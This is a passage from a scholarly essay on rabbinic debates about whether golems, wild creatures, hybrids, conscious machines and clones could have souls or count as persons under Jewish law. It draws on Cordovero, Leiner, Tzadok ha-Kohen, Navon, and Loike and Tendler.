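The more serious difficulty is that parents cannot bring down a soul either. The Talmud says that a human being has three partners: God, the father and the mother (Kiddushin 30b). On the usual understanding, the parents contribute to the body and God supplies the soul. Cordovero's premise that no human being can confer a soul therefore applies to babies as much as to golems. He also needs to claim that God gives souls to babies but never to golems. He may have thought this too obvious to argue for, but it does not follow from the limits of human power.

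### Silence as evidence

Samuel Eidels, known as the Maharsha, inferred from the silence of Rava's man that he had no neshamah, since Eidels equated speech with the power of the neshamah. In Grossman's translation, he identified the neshamah with the ruah that "ascends on high" in Ecclesiastes 3:21 and said that Rava's man had only the descending kind that animals have. Cordovero denied the golem any ruah at all, but the two probably agreed about the creature and used the word "ruah" differently.

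The verse is awkward for Eidels to rely on, because it begins "Who knows", and many translators read it as a question about whether the human spirit goes up and the animal's goes down.

Navon adds two more authorities who thought Rava could not supply what speech requires. Judah Loew, the Maharal of Prague, wrote that Rava did not have the power to bring a speaking soul into a man and so make a being like himself. The golem of the later Prague legend is usually mute, which is consistent with this opinion. The Hida wrote that the potential for intelligence and speech comes from God alone, citing the breath of life in Genesis 2:7. He denied the golem even the potential for speech, so his explanation would not apply to a mute human being.

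Both continue a medieval German tradition. Eleazar of Worms set the same limit in his reading of the Yom Kippur hymn, but still believed that the righteous could create a person. According to Nevins, he based his understanding of Sefer Yetzirah on traditions from his teacher Judah the Pious. Idel quotes an early fifteenth-century author, Shimshon ben Samuel, who copied Eleazar's reading of the hymn. He says that an expert can produce a body from water and the dust of virgin soil. It has vitality, but "even so it is called dead", because its maker cannot give it speech or knowledge of divine matters. Shimshon adds that the last letters of the Hebrew words for "breathed into his nostrils the breath of life" spell *hotam*, "seal", since man was the seal of creation. In a prayer book of 1560, excerpted in Sefaria's *What is a Golem?*, Naftali Herz likewise writes that people know how to make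 a new creature but cannot make it speak.

These writers had a reason to believe that people cannot give a golem a soul, whatever golems were like. Gershom Scholem, whom Idel quotes, thought that anyone who makes a golem is in some sense competing with God's creation of Adam. If only God can give a soul, no human maker can come close to matching that creation.

Not every medieval author accepted the limit. In a midrash that Idel dates to between the eighth and eleventh centuries, the prophet Jeremiah and his son Ben Sira study Sefer Yetzirah for three years until a man appears. The man starts to erase a letter of the inscription on his forehead with a knife. When they ask why, he tells them a parable about a builder whose admirers deserted him once others had learned his trade. He warns them that people will desert God for them in the same way, and tells them how to turn him back into dust.

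By Eidels's reasoning, this man had a neshamah. His warning also makes most sense if human beings can equal God's work, because a mute body that runs errands would be unlikely to tempt anyone to abandon God. Idel thinks the speech came into the midrash from another source, possibly Arabic, so it may not reflect anyone's considered view of what golems can do. But whoever compiled the story was evidently willing to include a golem that could argue.

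### Abulafia and the gnat

Rava said that the righteous could create a world if they wished, which seems exaggerated if people can make only soulless bodies. Navon reports that Meir Abulafia, a Spanish authority who died in 1244, defended Rava in his commentary *Yad Ramah*. Abulafia agreed that a human being cannot draw down a soul, but held that God will grant one to the golem if its maker is perfectly righteous.

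This puts the maker in roughly the position of a parent, who prepares a body and relies on God for the soul. Navon compares it with the computing pioneer Alan Turing's 1950 reply to the religious objection that a machine could not think because it had no soul. Turing wrote that people who built such machines would, like parents, be providing "mansions for the souls that He creates".

Abulafia accepted that only God can put a soul into a body. *Golem Mythical Creature or Historical Fact* reports a consensus on this point and, like many summaries of the debate, adds that man-made men are "subhuman at best". That does not follow, because God might choose to give a golem a soul.

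The text cited most often against human power over souls is a midrash on Genesis 12:5, which speaks of the souls that Abraham and Sarah "made in Haran". Rabbi Elazar ben Zimra says that if everyone in the world gathered to create a single gnat, they could not put a neshamah into it (Genesis Rabbah 39:14). The midrash therefore explains that the souls were converts, since the couple could not literally have made anyone. According to Nevins, however, one version of Sefer Yetzirah quotes the same words to show that Abraham succeeded in creating.

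Grossman objects to Asher Weiss's argument on the grounds that a single midrash is a weak basis for a doctrine. The passage supports this objection, because Rabbi Elazar mentions the gnat only to rule out one reading of a verse.

The midrash would also rule out too much. A gnat has only animal life, so "neshamah" cannot refer here to the distinctively human soul. If nobody can give even a gnat its life, then Hanina and Oshaya could not have made a calf, and Cordovero's golem could not have had "mere life" either. Weiss does not deny that the sages created life, so he has to make an exception for them, although Rabbi Elazar speaks of everyone in the world. Navon lists Weiss among those who agree with Abulafia, which suggests that the midrash can be reconciled with the calf if the sages prepared its body and God gave it life. But if the midrash is compatible with that, it is also compatible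 with God giving a golem a human soul.

### What nobody can observe

Nobody in this debate claims to have observed whether the man Rava created had a soul. Eidels inferred from the man's silence that he had no neshamah, and Cordovero inferred it from what he took to be the limits of human power. For Abulafia, the answer depends on the maker's merit, which is about as hard to observe as a soul. With ordinary people, everyone infers a soul from the fact that they were born.

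Tzadok ha-Kohen of Lublin believed that true speech comes from a holy soul that only Jews have. Grossman reports that he compared the speech of non-Jews to "the chirping of birds" and traced it to the forces of impurity. In his view, Rava's man could not speak at all because he lacked the holy soul needed for true speech and, having been made in holiness, had no access to the impure kind.

Tzadok decides whose speech is real by first deciding who has which soul, so nothing anyone said could count against his theory. He used it to dismiss the speech of most of humanity, and anyone could dismiss a golem's speech in the same way.

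### Does the soul explain the other criteria?

Navon argues that the soul is what the rival criteria have in common. He begins with Genesis 1, which says that God made human beings in his image. Commentators have taken the image to be reason, free will, creativity, moral sense, dominion over other creatures and much else. Navon thinks these are all capacities of the soul, and quotes Nahmanides, who says that man understands, speaks and does everything else through the neshamah.

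Navon then applies the idea to three tests that John Loike and Moshe Tendler proposed in 2003 for deciding whether a being, such as a clone, is human: formation in or birth from a human being, moral intelligence, and the ability to have children with a human being. Loike and Tendler suggest that passing any one test is enough. The tests have little to do with one another, but Navon interprets each as evidence of a human soul. He reasons that the soul enters a child in the womb, that moral intelligence is an exercise of the soul, and that only a being with a human body and soul could produce a human child.

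An advantage of Navon's theory is that it explains how signs with little in common can all be evidence of a soul, just as a fever, a rash and a blood test can all be evidence of the same disease. The theory also explains why a man in an irreversible coma is still a person. On Navon's account, his soul is still there, although he no longer shows any sign of it.

Nobody can observe a soul directly, so people have to infer it from signs, and the signs can conflict. Suppose that a being reasons well about right and wrong but was never in a womb and cannot have children. Someone who relies on birth will say that it has no soul, while someone who relies on moral intelligence will say that it does. Appealing to the soul cannot settle their disagreement, because they would first have to decide which sign to trust. Loike and Tendler have a rule for this case, that one sign is enough, but they can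 apply it without mentioning souls.

Navon's treatment of the coma has the same problem. He infers that the patient has a soul because a human mother bore him, whatever his mind can do. In a being without human biology, he would infer a soul from moral intelligence. In practice, he applies an origin criterion to human beings and a capacity criterion to everything else, and nobody can check that the soul inferred from birth is the same thing as the soul inferred from moral intelligence. He could fairly reply that a disease can also cause different symptoms in different patients, but doctors learned that by finding the same disease in all of them.

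Even if people could see souls, they could not use them alone to decide how the law of homicide applies. As the case of the fetus showed, the soul arrives well before birth, but full legal standing comes only at birth. Nothing in the sources Navon cites suggests that the soul changes at birth, so having a soul cannot be enough to make someone a legal person.

For these reasons, the soul seems to me to work much better as an explanation of the other criteria than as a criterion itself. The explanation still matters, because someone who thinks that abilities themselves make a person has to accept any being that has them, while someone who thinks they are only signs of a soul can say the signs are misleading. Navon avoids part of this disagreement by equating the human soul with human-level consciousness. Cordovero did not have to face the problem, because the only golem he was explaining did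 not speak. If a golem had answered Rabbi Zeira, Cordovero would have had to say either that a being with life but no soul can talk or that God had given it a soul.

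## Whether a more complete golem would be a person

Moses Cordovero thought that no golem could have a human soul, so he attributed the failure of Rava's man to a limit on all golems. Gershon Hanokh Leiner of Radzyn (1839–1891) agreed that Rava's man was not fully human, but he blamed Rava and thought that a better man could have made one who was. His contemporary Tzadok ha-Kohen of Lublin thought that Rava's man might already have had a complete mind, but that he lacked a kind of soul no human maker could supply.

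### The corpse in the house

Grossman reports that Leiner asked whether the corpse of a man made through Sefer Yetzirah conveys ritual impurity as an ordinary human corpse does. Leiner raised the question in *Sidrei Taharot*, in his treatment of Ohalot ("Tents"), the Mishnah tractate on impurity from the dead.

If an artificial man died at home, his neighbours would need to know whether he had been a human or an animal, because a human corpse conveys more severe impurity. It is the most severe source in the ascending list in *Mishnayos Keilim Perek 1 Mishnah 4*, and the only one on that list that conveys impurity through a tent, meaning to people and objects under the same roof that never touch it. Maimonides rules in *Tumat Met Chapter 5* that this impurity lasts seven days. Touching an animal carcass makes a person impure only until evening, and sitting in the same room with it has no effect.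 Priests would need to know even today, because they still avoid being under one roof with a human corpse.

The question assumes that a golem leaves a corpse. If Rava's man turned back into dust, he may not have left one.

The rule that a corpse conveys impurity through a tent comes from Numbers 19:14, quoted in Sefaria's *Sifrei Bamidbar 125.4*, which begins with a man (*adam*) dying in a tent. The verse has no condition about birth, unlike the verse about sacrifices that Tzadok used to disqualify a created bull. But *adam* is an awkward test of personhood. In the Talmud (Yevamot 61a), Rabbi Shimon bar Yohai argues that the word in this verse refers only to Israel, so the graves of non-Jews do not convey impurity through a tent. Maimonides adopted Rabbi Shimon's rule but still held that killing a non-Jew is forbidden. It would therefore be good evidence that a golem had been a person if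 his corpse conveyed impurity through a tent, but very little evidence against it if his corpse did not.

### How righteous the maker must be

Leiner based his answer on Rava's saying that the righteous could create a world if they wished. He took the saying literally and understood it to be about making men. He wrote that a perfectly righteous person could make "a perfect, genuine man, no different from the man that G-d created" (Grossman's translation), and that a less righteous person would make a less complete man.

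The standard for making a complete man is very high. Leiner's examples of people who could have done it are Benjamin, the son of Jacob; Amram, the father of Moses; Jesse, the father of David; and Kilab, the son of David. The Talmud (Bava Batra 17a) lists these four, but not Moses, as people who died only because the serpent in Eden had made all humanity mortal, and not for any sin of their own. Leiner asks, "Who do we have greater than Rava?" but concludes that Rava had not reached their level.

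This theory fits Rava's argument from Isaiah well, because if someone without sin could do what God does, someone with a few sins might do part of it. Cordovero's view fits less well, since on the plainest reading Rava claimed that the righteous could do more than bring down a soul.

But no source records that any of the four made a man, and all of them had been dead for more than a thousand years when Rava tried. Leiner's complete man is therefore only a theoretical possibility. His theory does answer one argument that an artificial man cannot count toward a quorum, which is that Joseph's brothers would have made a tenth man if he could. Leiner could answer that the nine brothers had just sold Joseph and so were not righteous enough to make a complete man. Benjamin, the only brother who was righteous enough, was absent.

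Leiner's verdict on Rava's man, that he was a beast in human form whom anyone was allowed to kill, is harder to defend. If a creature's humanity depends on its maker's righteousness, and righteousness comes in degrees, then a maker as good as Rava should have produced something close to a man. Jewish law does draw sharp lines across gradual changes, as when a boy turns thirteen, and Leiner may have thought the capacity for speech was such a line. But the law also recognizes intermediate statuses, such as that of a fetus, and Grossman's account doesn't explain why an almost complete man could not have one.

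Leiner held that a complete man would be human for corpse impurity, for the quorum, "and for all matters", which must include the law of homicide. To count in a quorum he would also have to be Jewish, and Leiner derived his Jewishness from an argument that Ashkenazi had raised and left undecided, that the works of the righteous are their offspring. In Leiner's theory, then, the maker's righteousness makes the creature both human and Jewish.

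### The mute man's mouth

Killing a mute human being is murder, and Navon cites Leiner among those who say so. Leiner therefore had to explain why silence counted against Rava's man. He answered that a mute human has the essential capacity for speech but cannot use it because "his mouth hurts him", while Rava's man lacked the capacity.

The phrase about the mouth comes from the Talmud's discussion of halitzah (Yevamot 104b), where it describes people who can hear but not speak. Deaf-mutes, according to the same discussion, lack understanding. Grossman writes that Leiner applied the phrase to deaf-mutes too, a more generous view than the passage's and closer to what people later learned about deafness.

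The distinction between lacking a capacity and being unable to use it makes sense. A pianist with a broken wrist still knows how to play, unlike someone who never learned, though neither can produce any music. But people know this about the pianist because they heard her play before the accident. A man who has been mute from birth has never spoken, and people credit him with the capacity for speech because he is human. That reason is not available for Rava's man, but he could still have had the capacity, since Rava might have made a complete man with a defective tongue. Leiner infers from the man's silence that Rava's work was incomplete, but he can rule out a sore mouth only by assuming that it was.

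Leiner could reply that Rabbi Zeira would never have destroyed a man whose only defect was that he could not speak. That reply is reasonable only if Rabbi Zeira could distinguish such a man from one who lacked more than speech.

### Tzadok's case for an intelligent golem

Tzadok thought the man's silence was less serious than a deaf-mute's. He made the argument in his dream journal, *Divrei Chalomot* ("Words of Dreams"). According to the Talmud, "words of dreams" have no effect in law (Sanhedrin 30a), but Tzadok's argument about the golem's mind does not depend on where he got it.

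Tzadok was replying to Jacob Emden, who had inferred from the silence of Rava's man that he had no understanding at all. Tzadok explained the rule about deaf-mutes by saying that people born deaf cannot learn from others, and that a person who becomes deaf later has a "deficiency in his brain", which he thought impaired intelligence as well. The second claim is poor medicine, but Tzadok's argument requires only that it not apply to the golem. Rava's man was never a child and had not lost his hearing through illness, so he could have had an adult's intelligence from the start, even if he could neither hear nor speak.

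Adam's case shows that a mind does not have to grow up. He had no childhood and no teachers, yet in the Talmud's timetable of his first day (on Sefaria), he names the animals only two hours after he receives a soul. But God made Adam, so his case leaves open whether Rava could have given the man he made a mind.

Tzadok claimed only that the man *may* have been intelligent. Reaching Rabbi Zeira's house doesn't prove that he was, since Emden's trained dog would also have reached it. But if Tzadok is right, the man's silence is very weak evidence about his mind, and Emden had hardly any other evidence. That would also damage Leiner's argument, which treats the silence as proof of a fundamental defect.

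Navon lists Tzadok among the authorities who held that the potential for intelligence and speech comes from God alone. That description fits what Tzadok wrote about speech better than what he wrote about intelligence.

### The rank he gave it

According to Grossman, Tzadok ranked this possibly intelligent man with non-Jewish human beings. He did so because he believed that a non-Jew's soul lacks a "portion from G-d above", a phrase from Job 31:2 that Jewish writers have applied to the soul since at least the early sixteenth century. The same belief underlies his claim that only Jews have true speech, and that everyone else's comes from the *sitra ahra*, the forces of impurity.

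Because Rava's man had neither kind of speech, Tzadok called him "bald from here and from there". The phrase comes from a Talmudic parable about a man with two wives. The young wife pulls out his white hairs, the old wife pulls out his black ones, and he ends up bald.

The theory has a long history in Kabbalah. *Sitra ahra*, Aramaic for "the other side", is a term from the Zohar, the central work of Jewish mysticism. The idea that the souls of non-Jews originate there appears in *Etz Hayyim*, in which Hayyim Vital set out the teachings of the sixteenth-century kabbalist Isaac Luria. The Tanya cites it in its first chapter. Tzadok inherited the claim and gave no evidence for it that an outsider could assess.

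Older and more central texts are difficult to reconcile with the view that "man" means Israel. The divine image in Genesis 1:26–27, with which Navon begins his account of personhood, belongs to the ancestors of all people. Genesis 9:6 invokes it again in a law given to Noah and his sons, the ancestors of all later nations. Rabbi Akiva calls man beloved because he was created in the image (Mishnah Avot 3:14), and adds separately that Israel is beloved because its people are called God's children. If "man" already meant Israel, he would not have needed to introduce Israel separately. Kedar, a modern writer whom Navon cites, even identifies the image with the moral intuition behind the seven commandments given to Noah, which bind all humanity.

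Speech has the same problem. Onkelos and Nahmanides both trace it to the soul that God breathed into Adam, who was not a Jew. Tzadok could say that most of Adam's descendants lost the gift, but nothing in the verse suggests this.

Tzadok's argument about the golem's mind depends on his reasoning about deafness and learning, not on where souls come from, so a reader can accept it while rejecting the theory of souls. The rank he gave the golem would then matter more than he intended, since a non-Jew is fully human and made in the image of God.

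Tzadok's ranking of the golem with non-Jews conflicts with his advice to return such creatures to dust as soon as they had served their purpose, because killing a non-Jew is bloodshed. If the creatures are human, he was advising people to make human beings and kill them after use. As with the Hida's suggestion about Rabbi Zeira, the fear that they might become dangerous would not make this lawful. Perhaps he meant the rank to describe the golem's soul and not its legal protection, or perhaps he relied on Ashkenazi's exemption for a being that did not form in a womb. He also denied that the golem had any afterlife, which Jewish tradition grants to righteous non-Jews, so he placed it below non-Jews in at least one respect.

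### If the man had answered

Suppose that Rava's man had greeted Rabbi Zeira, explained who sent him, and argued intelligently about a point of law.

Leiner would have had to regard a golem that could speak as a man. The actual creature was condemned because it could not speak, and Leiner's objection about Adam shows that he did not think birth was required. Destroying a speaking golem would therefore be murder. Leiner would presumably also have concluded that Rava was more righteous than people had thought.

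Tzadok would have had more to explain, because his theory implies that such a man cannot speak. If the golem spoke through a holy soul, he should rank with Jews. If he spoke through the sitra ahra, his maker had not made him in holiness, and his speech would be no better than what Tzadok believed the speech of other non-Jews to be. Nothing the golem said could show which was true. He would rank at least as high as a human being in either case, but the silent man already did.

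Leiner had higher hopes for artificial men than Tzadok did, yet he gave the only one in the Talmud the rank of an animal. Tzadok gave it a human rank, even though he thought little of most people's speech. Leiner's view depends much more on evidence, which favors a golem that can talk. A golem that can think but cannot show it would be safer if people accepted Tzadok's account of its mind, but not if they also followed his advice about what to do with it.

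### Using Leiner's argument for a machine

Leiner is the more attractive authority for someone arguing that a talking machine could be a person, because he held that a made being can be fully human and tied its status to its abilities. But his account of a complete man requires a maker who has never sinned, and no engineer meets that requirement.

How much this matters depends on why the maker must be righteous. Sinlessness may be needed only to make a true man through Sefer Yetzirah, and the man is then human because of what he is. If engineers could produce the same result in another way, their sins would not matter. Alternatively, the being may count as human only if its maker was righteous. Rava's saying is about sharing God's power to create, and a being made without that power might be incomplete however well it spoke. Meir Abulafia's view has a similar consequence, since he thought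 God would grant a golem a soul only if its maker was perfectly righteous.

The first reading seems better. Grossman reports that Leiner concluded an artificial man would be fully human insofar as he was fully sentient, which makes the man's own nature decisive. Rabbi Zeira also examined the man rather than Rava, and he would not have needed to speak to the man if the maker's record were enough to decide the matter.

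The maker's righteousness still matters, because Leiner's argument also relies on it to make the creature an Israelite. On his view, a machine built by ordinary people might be a person, but it would have no claim to be counted in the quorum.

Anyone who applies Leiner's view to a machine must also assume that the machine's words come from the capacity for speech Leiner had in mind, and that a human body is unnecessary. The second assumption is far from Leiner's own example, a man "no different" from the one God created. Some interpreters, among whom Navon lists Samson Raphael Hirsch, connect the divine image with the body as well as the mind. Navon responds by distinguishing persons from humans. He would count a machine with human-level consciousness as a person of a different species, which would have the moral rights and responsibilities of a human being but would not be allowed to marry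 one.

Leiner allowed only two possibilities for an artificial man: it was either a human being "for all matters" or a beast. He started with the question of whether its corpse conveys impurity. Applying his ruling literally to a machine would mean deciding whether a computer that has permanently stopped working makes everything under the same roof impure for seven days, as a human corpse does.

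## Wild men, hybrids and three tests for being human

Long before Leiner asked about a golem's corpse, rabbis in the Mishnah disagreed about the corpse of another manlike creature. The tractate Kilayim, which deals with the biblical ban on mixing species, mentions *adne ha-sadeh*, roughly "men of the field". The anonymous majority classes them as wild animals, but Rabbi Yose, a second-century sage, holds that their corpses convey impurity through a tent, as a human corpse does (Kilayim 8:5). The classification also mattered for farming, because a farmer may not yoke two species together, but a human being may plow alongside any animal.

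Neis, in *When a Human Gives Birth to a Raven* (2023), finds it unclear whether Rabbi Yose thought the field man was human or only that this particular animal has the status of a human once it is dead.

Nobody knows what the creature was. The Jerusalem Talmud (also called the Palestinian Talmud) adds a phrase that Neis translates as "lives from the fields". Medieval commentators took this to mean that a cord joined its navel to the soil and kept it alive. Maimonides had heard that it talked a great deal, in something like human speech that nobody could understand. Israel Lipschitz, in his nineteenth-century commentary *Tiferet Yisrael*, identified it with the orangutan, which he said people could train to chop wood, draw water, wear clothes and eat with a knife and fork.

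If the creature grew out of the ground, Rabbi Yose gave a human status to something that no woman had borne, which would make the field man the nearest thing in the Mishnah to a golem. But the Jerusalem Talmud derives his ruling from Numbers 19:16, extending the verse's rule about touching a corpse "in the open field" to a creature that grows in the field. So he may have been applying the verse without any theory of what the creature was. If Lipschitz was right that it was an ape, the majority's ruling implies that learning table manners does not make an ape human.

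The Tosefta, a companion collection to the Mishnah, explains how something could look human without being related to humans. It has a rule that no animal gives birth to a human and no human to an animal. It adds that every creature of the settled land has a counterpart in the wild, and every creature of the dry land has one in the sea. Neis reads the second rule as an explanation of the first: the field man is our double and not our cousin. (Pliny, the Roman naturalist, reported a similar belief about the sea as common opinion.)

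The siren is the human double in the sea. According to Neis, the Sifra, an early legal commentary on Leviticus, includes the siren among the sea creatures that Jews may not eat. Under the Sifra's ruling, her corpse does not convey impurity through a tent, because the verse about tents refers to a human being who dies.

Bekhorot 8a teaches that dolphins "are fruitful and multiply like human beings", and Rav Yehudah identifies them as "children of the sea". The plain meaning may be only that they bear live young, as dolphins do. But Rashi describes these creatures as half human and half fish, and says that one could become pregnant by a man. That contradicts the Tosefta's rule, and it matters for anyone who wants to define humans by whom they can have children with.

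### Births in animal form

The Mishnah also considers a woman who miscarries something shaped like an animal or a bird (Niddah 3:2). Leviticus 12 makes a mother impure for a set time after she gives birth, longer for a girl than for a boy. Rabbi Meir holds that a woman who miscarries in this way must observe the usual period. The sages disagree because they say anything without human form is not a child.

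This dispute is about the mother's impurity, not whether anyone could kill such a creature if it lived. The Babylonian Talmud follows Rabbi Meir's view a little further when Rabbi Jeremiah asks Rabbi Zeira whether a father could betroth a daughter of this kind (Niddah 23a). According to the Talmud, Jeremiah was trying, unsuccessfully, to make Zeira laugh.

The Jerusalem Talmud has a similar exchange on the same Mishnah. Rabbi Yasa reports Rabbi Yohanan's opinion that the face determines whether a creature counts as a child. One with a human body and an animal's face does not, but one with an animal's body and a human face does. The text then presents a hypothetical in which both have grown up. In Rosenfeld's translation in *Human Identity* (1977), the one with the animal's face is reading from the Torah when people tell it, "Come and be slaughtered". The one with the human face is plowing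 a field when people tell it to come and marry its brother's widow or release her by halitzah.

Rosenfeld, a rabbi and computer scientist, takes the passage as a reduction to absurdity, in which a rule about faces must be flawed if it would have a Torah reader slaughtered. On this reading, the passage does not establish that anyone who can read the Torah is human.

This seems right, so the Talmud is mocking Rabbi Yohanan's rule, not the idea that reading matters. The joke works only if the audience already agrees that nobody should slaughter a creature that reads the Torah. The passage therefore treats reading as strong evidence of humanity, but it is hard to derive a general test from it, for two reasons.

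Both creatures had human mothers. The whole discussion is about what a woman bears, and the one at the plow could owe halitzah only as the brother of a dead man. The joke is therefore also consistent with the view that birth alone makes a human being.

A test based on behavior would also make the plowing creature an animal, although a woman bore it. Later authorities do not accept that result. Rosenfeld cites Eleazar Fleckeles, a Prague rabbi of the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries, for the rule that a child of human parents is human whatever its form, and that killing it is murder. Perlow, in *Defining the Human Species*, adds that the Hazon Ish compared even a malformed miscarried fetus to a human being for the laws of burial and mourning.

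### Loike and Tendler's proposal

Modern writers have tried to turn such sources into a definition of a human being. Rosenfeld's *Religion and the Robot* (1966) considers three possible tests: birth from a woman, human form and intelligence. Requiring birth from a woman would probably exclude robots, androids and dolphins. A test of human form would exclude dolphins but not androids, and perhaps not even a robot in a man-shaped shell.

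In 2003, John Loike, a biologist, and Moshe Tendler, a rabbi and biologist, proposed three tests that kept birth but replaced human form with the ability to reproduce with a human, and intelligence with moral intelligence. Perlow calls these "necessary conditions", but they are sufficient conditions, because passing any one of them is enough. In *Revisiting the Definition of Homo Sapiens*, Loike and Tendler also credit the Talmud with biological, cultural and genetic criteria for the species.

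**Birth.** The Bible and the rabbis call man "born of woman", as in Job 14:1. Perlow traces the legal form of the test to Tzvi Ashkenazi's reading of "a man within a man". Ashkenazi held that only a being formed in a womb is protected. Loike and Tendler need just the converse, that any being formed in a womb is human. Their claim is much easier to defend, and Bleich's objection to Ashkenazi's reading does not apply to it.

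Taken literally, the test is still too broad. A tumor can form within a woman, and the sages of the Mishnah did not think that everything a woman miscarries is a child. Navon reports that Loike and Tendler would also accept a being that developed entirely in an incubator, if its cells came from a human. But human cells cannot be enough either, since a tumor has them too. The test seems to apply only once there is an offspring to classify, and it assigns that offspring to its parents' species, much as Chaim Soloveitchik did with the horse.

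**Moral intelligence.** After Adam and Eve eat the forbidden fruit, God says that man has become "as one of us, to know good and evil" (Genesis 3:22). Rashi explains that man, unlike cattle and beasts, is the only earthly being with this knowledge. Perlow stresses that Rashi is not talking about IQ or the ability to learn. Perlow also connects moral intelligence with the seven commandments given to Noah, which God could hardly have imposed on all humanity unless people could tell right from wrong, and adds that Maimonides and Rabbi Akiva included free will.

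**Fertility.** The Talmud (Sanhedrin 58a) interprets "and they shall be one flesh" (Genesis 2:24) as excluding animals, because a human cannot become one flesh with them. A passage in the Tosefta, quoted by Navon, states that no animal can become pregnant from a human, and no human from an animal. Loike and Tendler conclude that if a creature and a human produce viable offspring, "then, by definition, both parents must be human".

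The arguments for moral intelligence and for fertility both start from the premise that only humans have some trait, and infer that whatever has the trait is human. The inference is valid, but its conclusion depends on the premise being true. Rashi and the Tosefta were describing the creatures they knew. If a new creature had the trait, one could call it human, but one could equally well conclude that the trait was not unique to humans.

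### Is fertility a definition or a clue?

Rashi's siren passes the fertility test, since a man could make her pregnant, but according to the Sifra she is not human. Rashi and the Sifra may be describing different creatures, or Rashi may have misunderstood the passage about dolphins. But if we accept both texts as they stand, a creature can conceive by a man and still not be human.

Chimpanzees pose a less fanciful problem. Perlow quotes the biologist Lee Silver, who wrote that most scientists think a human-chimpanzee hybrid could probably develop and be born alive. If one were, its chimpanzee parent would be human by Loike and Tendler's definition. Any chimpanzee that could breed with that parent would also be human, because it could have offspring with a human, and the same reasoning would soon cover most of the species. Surely the sensible response would be to conclude that the Tosefta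 was wrong about biology.

Transplants could also make an animal fertile with humans. Loike and Tendler themselves wrote in 2008 that it might soon be possible to put human stem cells into animal fetuses so that the animals would produce human sperm and eggs. Perlow infers that an ape altered this way, if it had human offspring with a human, "would be biologically human".

Two other rules lead to the opposite conclusion. Perlow also cites the Talmud's ruling that a young shoot grafted onto an old tree takes on the status of the old tree (Sotah 43b). Under that rule, organs transplanted into an ape would become the ape's. Rosenfeld describes early twentieth-century authorities who held that a child born after an ovary transplant was the recipient's, whoever had donated the ovaries. They had only human patients in mind, and Rosenfeld thought that later knowledge of genetics might justify revising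 their rulings. He saw that the rule would give paradoxical results if the organs came from another species.

This suggests that fertility is evidence of being human, not a criterion for it. It is normally excellent evidence, because creatures that can breed together usually belong to the same kind. In the ape with human organs, fertility shows where the organs came from but very little about the ape. Navon, who takes all three tests as signs of a soul, also treats fertility as evidence.

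### Moral intelligence without a human body

Under Loike and Tendler's proposal, if passing any one test is enough, a being that knows good from evil is human even if it was never born, cannot have children and has no human body.

The serpent in Genesis, which appears just before the verse on which the test rests, is an awkward case. It discusses God's command with Eve and tells her that the fruit will give her knowledge of good and evil, and God punishes it for what it did. Yet the Bible compares it with the beasts of the field, and nobody counts it as human. A defender of the test could reply that the serpent did not really understand good and evil, but then a creature can talk fluently about moral questions without passing, which makes it much harder to know when something has passed.

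Perlow wavers on a similar case. An ape given enough human brain cells might acquire moral intelligence, which should make it human if passing one test is enough. Yet Perlow abandons that principle in a parenthesis, writing that "an intelligent ape remains an ape" because only humans have a neshamah. In the article's last paragraph, Perlow reverses this position, suggesting that if apes began to recognize this dilemma and work out answers from the ancient texts, the barrier between the species would be gone.

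A child of human parents is human even if it lacks human form. Rosenfeld reasoned that if being made by humans can take the place of having human parents, form should not matter for an artificial being either. He concluded that it is "conceivable that even an intelligent computer could be halakhically human". He tentatively extended this reasoning to intelligent dolphins and Martians, but presumed that the chimpanzees who had learned some sign language did not qualify.

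The "if" is the weak point in Rosenfeld's argument. A child's strange form is disregarded because its parents are human, and the computer has no human parents. Rosenfeld needs a separate reason to think that building something is like begetting it. The closest source is Ashkenazi's suggestion that the works of the righteous are their offspring, but Ashkenazi did not rely on it.

Navon avoids the problem by distinguishing persons from humans. He defines a human as a member of the species *Homo sapiens*, which requires both a human soul and a human biological body, since Genesis 2:7 describes both. Being born to a human or being able to have children with one indicates both soul and body, so either is enough to show that a being is human. Moral intelligence indicates only the soul, so a being that had it in another kind of body would be a person but not a human.

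He compares this with the view of the seventeenth-century philosopher John Locke, who defined a person as a thinking being that can "consider itself as itself" and distinguished being a person from being a man. Navon presents the distinction as part of his account of Loike and Tendler, but it amends their proposal, because they said that moral intelligence was enough to make a being human. The amendment is a good one because it allows Perlow's intelligent ape to be a person while remaining an ape, and a machine to be a person without belonging to a biological species.

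The amendment raises the question of whether the law of homicide protects a nonhuman person. Genesis 9:6 forbids shedding the blood of *adam*, "man". If that word means the human species, the verse does not protect a person of another species. If it means any being with the kind of soul that Navon identifies with God's image, then a nonhuman person is *adam*, at least in this verse. Navon cites the commandment "You shall not murder", which is compatible with his view because it names no victim, but does not support it. The field man is a partial precedent. On one reading of Rabbi Yose, an animal has human status for a single law, so a being can count as human in one respect without counting as human in every other. But that law protects people from a corpse's impurity and gives the field man no protection while he is alive.

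Navon holds that a conscious machine could not marry a human being because it would belong to a different species, but he gives no source for this. The obvious candidate is the Talmud's reading of "one flesh", which excludes animals as partners. The inability to have children cannot be the whole reason, because Jewish law allows infertile people to marry. The difference of species would have to matter in itself. Under Loike and Tendler's original rule, the machine would be human and this objection would disappear, although a Jew could marry it only if it was Jewish.

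A ban on marrying the machine would not be evidence that it isn't a person. Jewish law forbids a man to marry his sister and a priest to marry a divorced woman, yet killing either woman is murder.

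## Clones, embryos and artificial wombs

In February 1997, scientists at the Roslin Institute in Scotland announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from a cell of an adult ewe. In ordinary conception, a sperm and an egg each supply half of the DNA in the nuclei of the embryo's cells. The scientists made Dolly's embryo without sperm. They took the nucleus out of an unfertilized egg and used an electric current to fuse the egg with an udder cell. The current also made the egg start dividing, as a fertilized egg would. About six days later, they put the embryo into the womb of another ewe.

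This method, called nuclear transfer, produces a nearly identical twin, born later, of the animal that supplied the cell. The match is not exact because a small amount of DNA lies outside the nucleus and normally comes from the egg. Cattle breeders already had another kind of cloning. *Human Cloning* (Steinberg and Loike, 1998) describes it as separating the cells of an early embryo so that each grows on its own. Because that embryo begins with a sperm and an egg, the calves have a father and a mother in the usual way.

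The Roslin scientists produced only one healthy lamb from the 277 eggs they fused. In *Human Cloning and Halakhic Perspectives*, Loike and Steinberg (1998) nevertheless expected someone to clone a human being within a decade. No one is known to have done so, but in the late 1990s many scientists thought it was close, and rabbis wanted to know what such a child would be under Jewish law.

Jewish law had little precedent for cloning because, as Bleich explains, making a golem was the only form of asexual reproduction that rabbinic literature had discussed. By 2000, the comparison between clones and golems was familiar enough for a symposium on cloning to include a contribution called *Is a Human Clone a Golem?*

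### The case for calling a clone a golem

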